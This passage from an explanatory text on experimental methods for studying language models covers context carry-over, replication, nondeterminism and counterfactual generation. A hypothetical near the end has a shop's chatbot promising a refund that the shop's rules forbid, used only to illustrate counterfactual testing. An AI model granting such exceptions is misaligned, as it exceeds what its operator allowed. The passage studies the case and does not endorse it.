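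The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison at temperature zero with five models, two of them much newer. The two newer models' scores fell less than GPT-4o's in split conversations, but still considerably. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.193, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.137.

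Li and colleagues then replayed almost 3,000 of the finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Average scores rose by only 0.027, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores for calling software functions rose by 0.223, while scores for writing code fell by 0.133, perhaps because the model can build on a half-written program. In a smaller sample, padding the replacement text to the length of the original replies did not change the benefit, so the shorter transcript does not explain it.

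Some of the reversals must be noise. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and ran 60 of the most consequential replacements three times each. For 17 of the 60, the three runs differed on whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing.

### An essay about Vladimir Putin

The clearest dispute over carry-over concerns attitudes. Psychologists study this in people with a procedure called induced compliance, in which they ask a participant to write in favour of something she opposes. Afterwards she often opposes it less. The shift is larger, or only appears, when she believes she chose to write the essay. The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions clash, and adjust whichever is easier to adjust. For example, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji said in the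 Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) that a smoker who learns that smoking kills is more likely to question the evidence, or to think of a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90, than to stop.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), including Banaji, tried the procedure on GPT-4o. They had it write 50 essays in praise of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. After each essay, they announced an unrelated task and asked four questions about Putin, to be answered on seven-point scales. They asked for the model's true view, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. The average rating was 1.04 standard deviations above the mean of all the ratings after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after a hostile one and almost exactly at the mean after the control.

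The researchers recognised that a favourable essay in the context window may simply make favourable text more likely to follow, which needs no theory of dissonance. They reasoned, however, that this effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice. In a second study, with 900 runs, half the prompts told GPT-4o to write a particular essay, and the other half said it could choose freely but added that one kind would be more useful. They predicted that this difference in wording would have no effect, but the gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 standard deviations when the essay was assigned and 2.32 when the choice was nominally free. Better essays did not seem to be the reason, since the difference remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays' quality and tone. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self,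 but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

Lehr and colleagues also stress that these effects are much larger than any in research on people. That comparison is weak because runs of one model often vary less than people do. Their measure of effect size, Cohen's $d$, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of answers within the groups, so the same difference gives a larger $d$ when answers vary less.

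In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disputed the idea that the model was persuaded by its own act. They repeated the first study three times and added a condition in which the user's message supplied the essay. Ratings moved in the direction of the essay whether the model wrote it or the user supplied it. The same happened when they put the whole exchange into one long message and labelled the essay as the user's or the model's. They also objected to treating the context window as a rival hypothesis, since everything in a conversation affects a model through it.

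The critics' experiments show convincingly that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have written anything. They are less convincing about the effect of choice, because the critics repeated only the first study. Cummins and colleagues address choice with a general argument that models react strongly to small changes of wording, and that nobody has shown that "you can freely choose" is more than such a change. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny attributing feelings to the model and say they claimed only that it mimics dissonance. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

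A better test would keep the essay identical and change only the sentence that offers the choice, using several paraphrases of it and some equally polite sentences that offer no choice. If every version that offers a choice increased the shift and none of the others did, the evidence that choice has an effect would be much stronger. The effect would still be limited to one conversation, because the next conversation with GPT-4o starts from the same weights as before, whereas a student who has talked herself into liking a policy may later vote for it.

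### Distressing stories and anxiety questionnaires

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire with 20 questions about how anxious a person feels at the moment. With no text before the questionnaire, the model scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the score fell, but not to its original level.

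The result has a practical use whatever the score means. If a support chatbot answers differently after a user has described an assault, its developers need to know, and a calming passage in the prompt may be an easy way to correct it. Tobias Spiller, one of the researchers, said in a University of Zurich press release that the approach could make such systems more stable without much retraining. The release leaves open what happens in longer conversations.

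The word "anxiety" implies more than that. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes a self that persists through time and a body that a threat can harm. Nobody has established that current models have either. The score also has a simpler explanation. The training text contains many accounts of how people feel after an ambush and after a breathing exercise, so a model that continues the text plausibly will produce a score that rises after the first and falls after the second.

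In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) tested this suspicion. They showed the stories and exercises to three models from companies other than OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, and asked what a person who had read them would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. An anxiety-like state and a good continuation of the text would therefore lead to the same scores, so the GPT-4 experiment can't show whether GPT-4 has such a state.

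When Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on four models, the score rose and fell in all of them. They did not reproduce the fall that Ben-Zion and colleagues had reported after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which was included as a neutral text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercises than in any of the forecasts, and kept doing so in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to examine that model's workings, and not yet as a sign of relief. They also point to a study in which Wekenborg and colleagues induced sadness and anxiety in several models and then had them read a mindfulness exercise. The exercise lowered ratings by more than half in models that had read nothing upsetting, so a falling score is poor evidence that a treatment has relieved anything.

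### Description, consequences and perturbation

Whether we can learn anything about the machine from a change like this depends on how the experimenter caused it. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three ways of causing such a change, and the reason to do so comes from an experiment on people. Olsson and Phelps made participants afraid of a face by giving them a shock after it, letting them watch someone else get the shock, or telling them that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, those who had felt or watched the shock still reacted, but those who had only been told about it did not.

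The anxiety experiment used description, meaning input that names, describes or shows the state. Asking a model to play a nervous person is also description, and the Putin essay arguably is too, because it displays the attitude that the questions then measure. If the answers change after a description, that shows only that the text altered them. To claim more, a researcher has to show that people or models who know the literature, but took no part in the experiment, would not have predicted the change.

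A machine's state can also result from the consequences of its own actions, such as receiving or not receiving rewards, without being named in the input. Schulz and Scheuber tested this in an earlier study on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards during training, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. Because the copies were identical beforehand, the difference in their histories must have caused the difference in learning. A study of two people could not establish this so simply. Schulz and Scheuber still consider the explanation unsettled, because they never gave an untrained copy a written account of each history to see whether reading it would have the same effect.

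The third route is perturbation, in which the experimenter changes the model's weights or the values it computes while running. This corresponds to lesioning an animal's brain. If the input is identical in every condition, it can't explain a difference in the answers, so the researcher can conclude that the altered part affects the behaviour. She still has to rule out general damage by checking that unrelated abilities survive. Researchers also often calculate the change from texts about fear or sadness, in which case the difference in behaviour may come from a character the model learned from such texts.

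Researchers also need to establish whether the change outlasts the conversation. A change that disappears in a fresh conversation was in the context, and the model is the same as before, while a change that survives is in the weights. Neither the anxiety experiment nor the Putin experiment produced a lasting change, so neither can support a claim that its treatment altered something durable.

Schulz and Scheuber applied these distinctions to 43 studies. Two language models coded the studies, Claude Opus 5.5 first and then GPT-6 Astra independently, and they agreed on the route in 41 of the 43. None of the studies on machines trained on text had tested whether text continuation explained the result, and no study that described a language model in psychiatric terms had produced the state through consequences alone. One study with a promising design let chatbots set their own bets on a losing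 slot machine. But half of its prompts hinted that the machine might have hidden patterns, and the chatbots' reasoning showed an illusion of control mostly under those prompts.

### When a new conversation is not a fresh start

Everything above assumes that a new conversation begins with only the researcher's prompt, but many products now carry text over from earlier sessions. A chat assistant with a memory feature saves facts about its user, or passages from earlier chats, and the software adds them to later prompts. Agents that work on long projects write notes to a file and read it when they start again. The model's weights stay the same in both cases.

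Suppose someone runs the coffee study by hand, in one account, with memory switched on. After a few runs, the assistant saves a note that this user keeps asking about a bag of coffee, sometimes at $5 and sometimes at $8. Later runs have both prices in the prompt, so they are no longer blind to the other condition, and the contrast effect that separate groups should prevent returns. The runs also stop being independent. If the shared notes produce a correlation of only 0.05 between any two of the 200 answers, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 ≈ 11, and the overall share of "yes" answers is about as precise as an estimate from 18 independent runs.

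Saved memory is a reason to prefer the programming interface to the chat window, since a request through the programming interface normally contains only what the researcher's program puts in it. Lehr and colleagues collected their data through the chat interface, according to Cummins and colleagues, who ran one of their three repeats of the study that way and two through the programming interface. The basic shift appeared in both interfaces, so saved memory is unlikely to explain it.

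An agent also leaves traces outside its notes. If it puts a bag of coffee in a web shop's basket in one run, the coffee may still be there when the next run starts. Deleting the notes won't remove it, so the researcher has to restore the whole environment, including files, accounts and browser data, to the same saved state before each run.

Further training is the hardest kind of carry-over to undo. A company that keeps training its assistant on users' ratings may change the weights between the first and third weeks of a study, and users have no setting that restores the old ones. Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the original and starting every condition from it. Schulz and Scheuber add that if these researchers want to measure learning, the copies must also have the same running statistics, which the training procedure keeps between steps,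 because these affect how the model learns later but not its current answers.

| Where the earlier session survives | Does a new conversation remove it? | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | Ask each question in its own conversation, or randomize the order | Which questions shared a conversation, and in what order |
| Saved user memory and standing preferences | No | Switch them off and delete what is there, or use the programming interface | The interface, the account settings and any text that remained |
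| An agent's notes, files and accounts | No | Restore the same starting state before every run | The starting state, in full if possible |
| Weights | No | Use one fixed version, or start each condition from the same copy | The version, the dates and any training between sessions |

Settings meant to keep sessions separate do not always work, so they are worth checking. The researcher can mention an invented word in one session and ask for it in the next. A correct answer would show that information had carried over. She can also compare the early runs with the late ones, which should differ only by chance if nothing carries over.

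Sometimes a study needs to test memory itself. A shop that plans to sell an assistant that remembers customers learns little from testing it with memory turned off. It should give each simulated customer a separate account, let memory carry over between that customer's sessions, and count each customer, rather than each session, as one observation.

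## Running the same experiment again

Suppose another researcher doubts the result of the coffee study on people and repeats it. She can copy the wording and the prices and hire the same survey firm, but she can't test the same 200 people in the same state. They have bought more coffee since then, perhaps at higher prices, and some will remember the question. If she recruits 200 new people, they will differ from the first 200 in ways that nobody recorded.

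Psychologists can therefore ask only whether a new sample gives a similar result, and often it doesn't. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers who repeated 100 published psychology findings, reported that well under half had replicated. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober, 2025) describes how researchers disagree about how alarming such figures are. Fanelli considers talk of a crisis unwarranted, because even in a healthy field some findings won't replicate, especially as methods and populations change. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that science needs many failures to make progress, possibly about as many as it has now.

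A replication can also fail when the effect is real, because success usually means a statistically significant result in the new study. If raising the price to $8 reduces purchases by 21 points, a new study with 100 people at each price will find a significant fall about 86% of the time. If the first study overestimated the effect by chance and the true fall is 10 points, the new study will find a significant fall only about 30% of the time.

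Language models remove only part of this difficulty. A model's weights don't age, it keeps no memory of the first study, and anyone can send it the same prompt again. But the results can still differ, partly because of how computers add numbers and partly because companies keep changing their models.

### Exact repetition, replication and robustness

Repeating a study on a language model can mean several things. In an exact repetition, the same model version, prompt and settings produce identical output, such as the same 200 answers in the same order. In a replication, the researcher repeats the design with, say, 200 new runs and looks for the same result or the same spread of results. A result is robust if it still holds when the wording, settings, version or model changes.

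Researchers use "replicability" and "reproducibility" in conflicting ways. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) use "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data and model, and "reproducibility" for getting similar findings when applying the same model to new data. They add that some disciplines swap the two terms. Readers therefore have to check what a writer means by "reproducible".

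Nobody can repeat an experiment exactly with human participants, and psychology manages without doing so. With an AI model, exact repetition is mainly useful for checking a colleague's work. If a second researcher runs the published prompts and gets the same 200 answers, she knows that the report is accurate and complete. But she learns nothing new about the model, because the first researcher had already recorded those answers. She needs new runs to find out whether the first 200 were unusual, and other models to find out whether the result applies to more than one product.

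### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, even on a researcher's own machine. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025.

The explanation begins with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited count of significant digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

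$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, adding 0.1 to the huge number changes nothing, because 0.1 is far too small to show up in the digits the computer keeps. The effect also appears with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

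A language model computes its scores from a very large number of sums, and the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work. Imagine a computer that rounds every result to three significant digits and adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If one processor core adds them from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds this to 1230, and does the same twice more, so the total is 1230. If two cores share the work, the first adds 1230 and 4 and gets 1230 after rounding, while the second adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Adding these two results gives 1238, which rounds to 1240.

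The answers vary because the order of addition, which affects the rounding, changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. When there are many requests, each core of the graphics chip can work through whole sums by itself, but when there are few, the software splits each sum among several cores to keep them all busy. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people sent requests at the same moment, which the user can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation isn't caused by cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. When it ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results agreed to the last bit.

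Nearly all of these differences are harmless. They matter when two tokens have almost equal scores, because a tiny change can then alter which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer follows from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to the large open model Qwen3-235B. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where the model gives Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

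In this test, an answer of one or two sentences would therefore have been the same all 1,000 times. The one-word coffee answer is even less likely to vary if the model clearly favours it. If "yes" has a probability of 90%, its score is 2.2 higher than the score for "no" (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1), and rounding is very unlikely to close that gap. If the probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%, the gap is only 0.004, and rounding could easily change the answer.

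Models that reason at length before answering lose this protection, because even a one-word answer comes after a long text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found the problem especially pronounced in such models in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Small rounding differences in the early tokens can change the line of reasoning and so affect accuracy. The answers also changed with the number and type of graphics chips, so two laboratories with identical weights may still get different texts.

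### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When it repeated the Feynman test with this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change makes the software slower, because it can no longer divide each sum in whichever way is fastest. On a much smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix.

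Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a faster version of the fix for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. It slowed the program by about 34% on average, compared with about 62% for the original fix. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary software produced as many as 18 different outputs for the same input, while the new version always produced one. An academic study that needs a few thousand short answers can easily accept that slowdown to get exact repetition, but a company that serves millions of users has less reason to do so.

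For behavioural research, the more valuable part of LMSYS's work is that it also makes answers repeatable above temperature zero. Ordinary software draws each token with a fresh random number. The new version calculates the randomness from a seed $s$ that the researcher supplies, and then picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{z(v)}{T} + g_v(s),$$

where $z(v)$ and $T$ are the score and the temperature, as before, and $g_v(s)$ is a pseudo-random number from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. This distribution has a convenient property: each token comes out on top with exactly the probability it would have had in an ordinary draw. A researcher can therefore run the coffee prompt at temperature 1 with seeds 1 to 200 and get the usual mixture of "yes" and "no". Anyone who runs the same software and weights on the same kind of machine with those seeds should get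 the same 200 answers.

This removes the best argument for setting the temperature to zero. In the coffee example, that setting made the effect of the price disappear. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova and Hansson, 2025) tested whether models' answers to published behavioural experiments could predict which findings would replicate with people. It found that low temperatures left too little variation in the answers and biased the estimated effects.

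Many studies cannot be repeated, regardless of rounding, because the material needed to run them is incomplete. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models. Only five were complete enough to run, and the team could not fully reproduce any of them. Lin sensibly recommends recording at least the provider, the exact model version, the date of each query, the temperature and other sampling settings, the prompts, the raw outputs and the code.

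### When the model changes

Lin's list includes the version and the date because the model behind a product name can change without notice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give a current example from OpenAI's programming interface, which offers GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-pro and GPT-5.5-chat-latest, among others. OpenAI silently updates the ones with "latest" in their names, so a researcher who uses such a name in January and again in June may be testing two different sets of weights. Choosing a fixed version avoids this, although the provider can still change the surrounding software or add hidden instructions to the prompt.

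In 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling measured the consequences for sorting texts into categories, a common task in political science. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the three researchers gave the same models the same texts repeatedly over several months, and in a separate test repeated one task many times and averaged the output. In both tests, the labels varied enough to change the results of statistical analyses that used them, including whether a result was significant.

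Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also had crowd workers, people paid small sums for short online tasks, label texts over repeated rounds. The models' labels varied more between rounds than the workers' did, except for those from a version of Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download, which they ran on their own machine. They concluded that nobody can exactly regenerate the proprietary models' output, and that the result also depends on a tool that may change or disappear. Crowd workers share only the first disadvantage, since a different crowd tends to produce much the same average.

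Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but call the comparison lopsided. It covered several models but only a single pool of human workers, which would vary less. A fair test would compare several models with several pools. They ask how stable the human labels would look if three new research assistants did the task each month, and point out that even one coder would probably label some texts differently a year later.

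The objection is right about differences between models, but it is weaker against the repeated rounds, which compare one named product with one pool of workers. That is about as even as such a comparison can be. The Llama result also suggests that much of the instability comes from how companies run and update their models. A researcher who sees only the product name can't separate this from instability in the model itself.

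She can at least find out whether the change is larger than chance would produce. Say that 90 of 100 runs produce a "yes" to the $5 coffee in January and 78 of 100 in June. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 5, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. But the new weights, the new software or a different host could each have caused it. If the first researcher had also spread her runs over several days in January, her results would show how much the answers vary without any known change.

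### Behaviour and ability

A change in a model's answers doesn't always mean that its ability has changed. In 2023 researchers disputed whether GPT-4 had got worse at recognising prime numbers. Some pointed to a later version's lower scores. Others replied that the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability.

A little algebra shows how both could be right about the numbers. Let $h$ be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and $f$ the share of other numbers that it also calls prime. If a proportion $q$ of the numbers in a test are primes, the model's score is

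$$qh + (1-q)(1-f).$$

Suppose an early version labels nearly every number prime, with $h$ and $f$ both at 0.95, and a later one labels almost none prime, with both at 0.05. On a test made up only of primes, the score falls from 95% to 5%. On a test in which half the numbers are primes, both versions score 50%, the same as random guessing. Since $h - f$ is zero for both, neither version can distinguish primes from other numbers, and the drop on the first test reflects a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability.

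This would be little help to somebody who had built a product on the old answers. It is also little help for most of the research described here, because a question about buying coffee has no right answer and the study measures the tendency to say "yes" itself. The distinction is still useful for deciding which part of a finding has replicated. If the old version said "yes" 90% of the time at $5 and 70% at $8, and a new version says it 80% and 60% of the time, then the claim about how often the model buys coffee has failed, but the claim that the higher price lowers the rate by 20 percentage points has replicated.

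### Recovering the same distribution

If a replication can't be expected to produce identical output, it needs another standard. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose one based on distributions. The original researchers run their task several times on a fixed version of the model and report the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. Similar margins apply to the spread, to how often the labels of individual items change, and to the results of any later statistical analysis.

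In effect, this replaces computing's standard, that the same program should return the same result, with the one psychologists have always had to use. The new standard works well for language models because repeating a run costs so little. The details need care, though, as an example from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's own data shows. Three runs of the open model Gemma 4 on a set of political advertisements scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy. Their standard deviation is about 0.001, so under this standard a fourth run would have to fall between roughly 0.511 and 0.515.

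Three runs are too few to estimate a spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 22% of correctly run repeats would land outside a margin of two standard deviations calculated from three runs, compared with about 6% for a margin calculated from 30. The same margin is too wide if both researchers average 30 runs and compare the averages. Two such averages typically differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation ($\sqrt{2/30} \approx 0.26$), so a difference nearly eight times that size would still fall within the margin.

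A better approach is to start from the size of difference that matters. For example, a retailer might change its plans if the effect of price on the model's answers differed by more than 5 points between two studies. For two honest studies to agree that closely 95% of the time, each needs about 920 runs at each price, or about 3,700 runs in total. The same precision in the human version of the experiment would take nearly 6,000 people, which is why psychologists rarely achieve it.

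The average can also hide a complete change. In the 11–20 money request game, a version that always asks for 17 shekels and a version that asks for 14 half the time and 20 the other half have the same average, yet they never give the same answer. A simple measure of the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $i$ runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1, as here, if they don't overlap at all. Because chance alone pushes $D$ above zero, the researcher needs something to compare it with. She can split the original runs at random into two halves many times over, calculate $D$ between the halves, and see whether the value for the new version, calculated from samples of the same size, stands out.

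Agreement between runs doesn't make a result correct. Gemma 4's scores were almost perfectly stable at about 0.51, an unimpressive accuracy. A model that makes the same mistakes every time will lead everyone who uses it to the same wrong conclusion. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore also want researchers to check a model's labels against those of experts and correct for the bias.

A result may also replicate consistently with one model but not hold with another. Economists often estimate how AI will affect employment by asking a language model which tasks in each occupation it could help with. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores* applied the most widely used scoring rules to identical tasks with three leading models, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. In an analysis of counties, the estimated effect was negative and significant with one model's scores,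 and positive but not significant with another's. Repeating the analysis with the same model could give the same result every time without showing which model's estimate is right.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend running several models from different developers and comparing where they go wrong. If they all fail on the same texts, those texts are probably ambiguous, or the models share a weakness because their training data overlap, and averaging their answers won't help. If they fail on different texts, combining their answers can cancel some of the errors, whereas a study that used only one of them would carry that model's bias into its conclusions.

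### Findings about models that no longer run

Providers also withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can replicate studies done on them. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) warns social scientists that this will happen to work done with older OpenAI models. Language researchers were already arguing about the problem when GPT-3 was new, and *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes some of their recollections. Julian Michael remembered the term "API science", named after the programming interfaces through which companies sell access. Critics used it to complain that research on a product was not reproducible, and others replied that this was where the frontier was. Anna Rogers complained that finding out what GPT-3 could do amounted to "product testing for free".

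Failed replications are hard to interpret once the original model has been withdrawn. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested several published techniques for improving models' reasoning, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding an emotional appeal or having the model read the question twice. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. An earlier version of the study, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024), reported no significant differences for nearly all the techniques and attributed this partly to weak methods in the original research. That may well be right. But a technique could also have worked on an older model and stopped working on its successors, and no experiment can check this once the older model is gone.

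How much a finding loses when the model is withdrawn depends on what the finding was about. Some results hardly depend on the model. Sun and Zhang's result about temperature and brand shares, for instance, follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities, not from anything specific to GPT-4o. A finding about one product's behaviour, however, now describes only the past. It can still matter, for example to someone investigating the advice that the product gave to millions of people, but the saved outputs are then the only evidence. This is a strong reason to publish every raw answer and not only the averages.

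Old results are also irreplaceable for studying how models have changed. Aher and colleagues, for instance, could link their simulated participants' implausibly exact answers to later training only because they could still run the earlier models.

A finding about a withdrawn model is worth much less as a guide to what a current model will do. Human populations change slowly, and psychologists still cite studies from 1970 even though the people tested have changed since. The next release of a model, however, may have had quite different training. Until someone reruns the study, the old result is a reason to look for the same behaviour but only weak evidence that it is still there.

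### What open weights solve

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and keep it. This solves the problems of silent updates and retirement, since no company can alter or withdraw a copy on a researcher's own disk. The researcher can also control the temperature, seed and batch size, and read the model's probabilities directly. Spirling recommended such models for research in 2023, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want them to be central to social science. They report that models with 20 to 40 billion weights often perform well at a reasonable cost. Renting a graphics chip for the models and tasks they tested often costs between 50 cents and $1.50 an hour. Models with 70 billion weights or more are difficult and expensive to run locally.

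Many researchers avoid that trouble by sending their prompts to a company that runs open models for them, but they then lose part of the benefit. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie tested the standard advice to use open weights at temperature zero. They had models classify sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, the forwarding service that Marks and Vollberg also used, and found the advice insufficient because the service sends requests to different hosts. A researcher who uses such a service should choose one host, if the service allows it, and name it in the paper. If she runs the model herself, she should save the software as well as the weights and note the type of chip.

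Researchers can't tell from open weights how a model came to behave as it does. Developers seldom publish the training data, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera know of only one notable family of models, OLMo, whose training is fully transparent. Researchers also can't substitute an open model for a closed one when the closed one is the subject of the study. A retailer that plans to install a proprietary assistant has to test that assistant, even if it is awkward to test.

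The researcher can still run the study on an open model at the same time. If both models buy less coffee at $8, other people can examine the effect in the open model for as long as they like. If only the proprietary model does, she should say so prominently and publish all its answers, because nobody will be able to collect more once the provider withdraws it.

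## Testing the same subject under both conditions

The coffee experiment on people never measured what the higher price did to any one shopper. A woman who saw the bag at $5 said yes, and nobody knows what she would have said at $8. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Write $Y(1)$ for her answer at $8 and $Y(0)$ for her answer at $5, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The effect of the price on her is

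$$Y(1) - Y(0),$$

and no experiment can observe both terms. Asking her again at the other price doesn't help, because by then she has already answered once. Holland's own example is a child in fourth grade, who cannot spend the same year on both a new arithmetic course and the old one.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One, which he called the statistical solution, uses randomly assigned groups to estimate the average effect, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, instead of the effect on each individual. Different individual effects can produce the same average. If the share of shoppers who say yes falls from 62% to 41%, 21 in every 100 might change from yes to no. Or 40 might change to no while 19 others change to yes because a more expensive coffee seems better to them. The two groups' answers would look the same in either case.

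Holland's scientific solution is to test one object twice and assume that nothing relevant has changed in between. Anyone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which Holland called temporal stability, and that earlier flicks have had no lasting effect, which he called causal transience. A laboratory scientist may also treat two carefully prepared specimens as the same object. Holland stressed that these assumptions can't be tested, though careful work can make them plausible. They are unrealistic for shoppers, but a researcher who studies a language model can come close to making them true.

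### Changing one input at a time

A model's output depends on three things:

$$\text{output} = f(\text{weights}, \text{context}, \text{chance}).$$

The context is all the text in the context window, and chance means the random numbers the software uses to draw tokens. A computer can store the weights, the context and the random numbers, so a researcher can keep two fixed and change the third. Changing the price in the prompt shows the effect of the price, and changing the weights shows the effect of training. Changing only the random numbers shows how much the answer varies when the prompt and weights stay the same. She can also rerun the model with nothing changed. Identical output is good evidence that the set-up is stable, although the rounding differences described in the previous section can make the outputs differ.

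Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model promises a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. The customer had mentioned that she had just been in hospital, and the shop wants to know whether this made a difference. A researcher saves the conversation up to just before the promise, then makes a copy and replaces "I have just been in hospital" with "I have just been on holiday". The researcher has the model continue each version 100 times, at the shop's usual temperature. Someone who can't see which version each reply came from then counts the replies that promise a refund.

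Suppose that 62 of the 100 replies in the hospital version promise a refund, and 41 of the 100 in the holiday version do. These counts match those in the coffee experiment on people, so the difference is again 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.07. In the coffee experiment, the standard error reflected differences between shoppers, but here it reflects only the randomness in sampling tokens from one model at one point in one conversation.

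One continuation of each version would not have been enough, because a single token can change everything that follows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" or "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Two replies to the customer might likewise differ because of one randomly sampled token near the start, regardless of what she had said about her health.

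### Reusing the same random numbers

The 200 replies show that mentioning the hospital made a refund more likely, but not whether this customer would have got her refund without mentioning it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interventions, which change something and draw new outcomes, from counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on one particular occasion. Two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, so replaying the original run with the edited sentence and the original random numbers may not settle the question.

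In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) edited text written by two small open models and had the models continue it with the same random numbers as before. Reusing the seed was not enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens, which would shift the random numbers to the wrong positions. They therefore saved the state of the random number generator at every token. In one test, Llama 3 8B had written a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. They renamed her Maeve and had the model continue from the end of the first sentence. With new random numbers, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it stayed the same for a while before diverging, when Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

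It doesn't follow that Maeve's happy ending is what "would have happened". The answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, and many methods give every token the right probability. Suppose that the shop's model starts its reply with "Refund", "Exchange" or "Sorry", with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the hospital version and 20%, 30% and 50% in the holiday version. A simple method lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the word on which a random number falls. The order of the words doesn't affect their probabilities. It does affect the counterfactual, as these chances show for runs that originally began with "Refund":

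| How the software draws the word | "Refund" after the edit | "Exchange" after the edit | "Sorry" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line, in the order Exchange, Refund, Sorry | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| On a line, in the order Refund, Exchange, Sorry | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Gumbel method | 40% | 14% | 46% |

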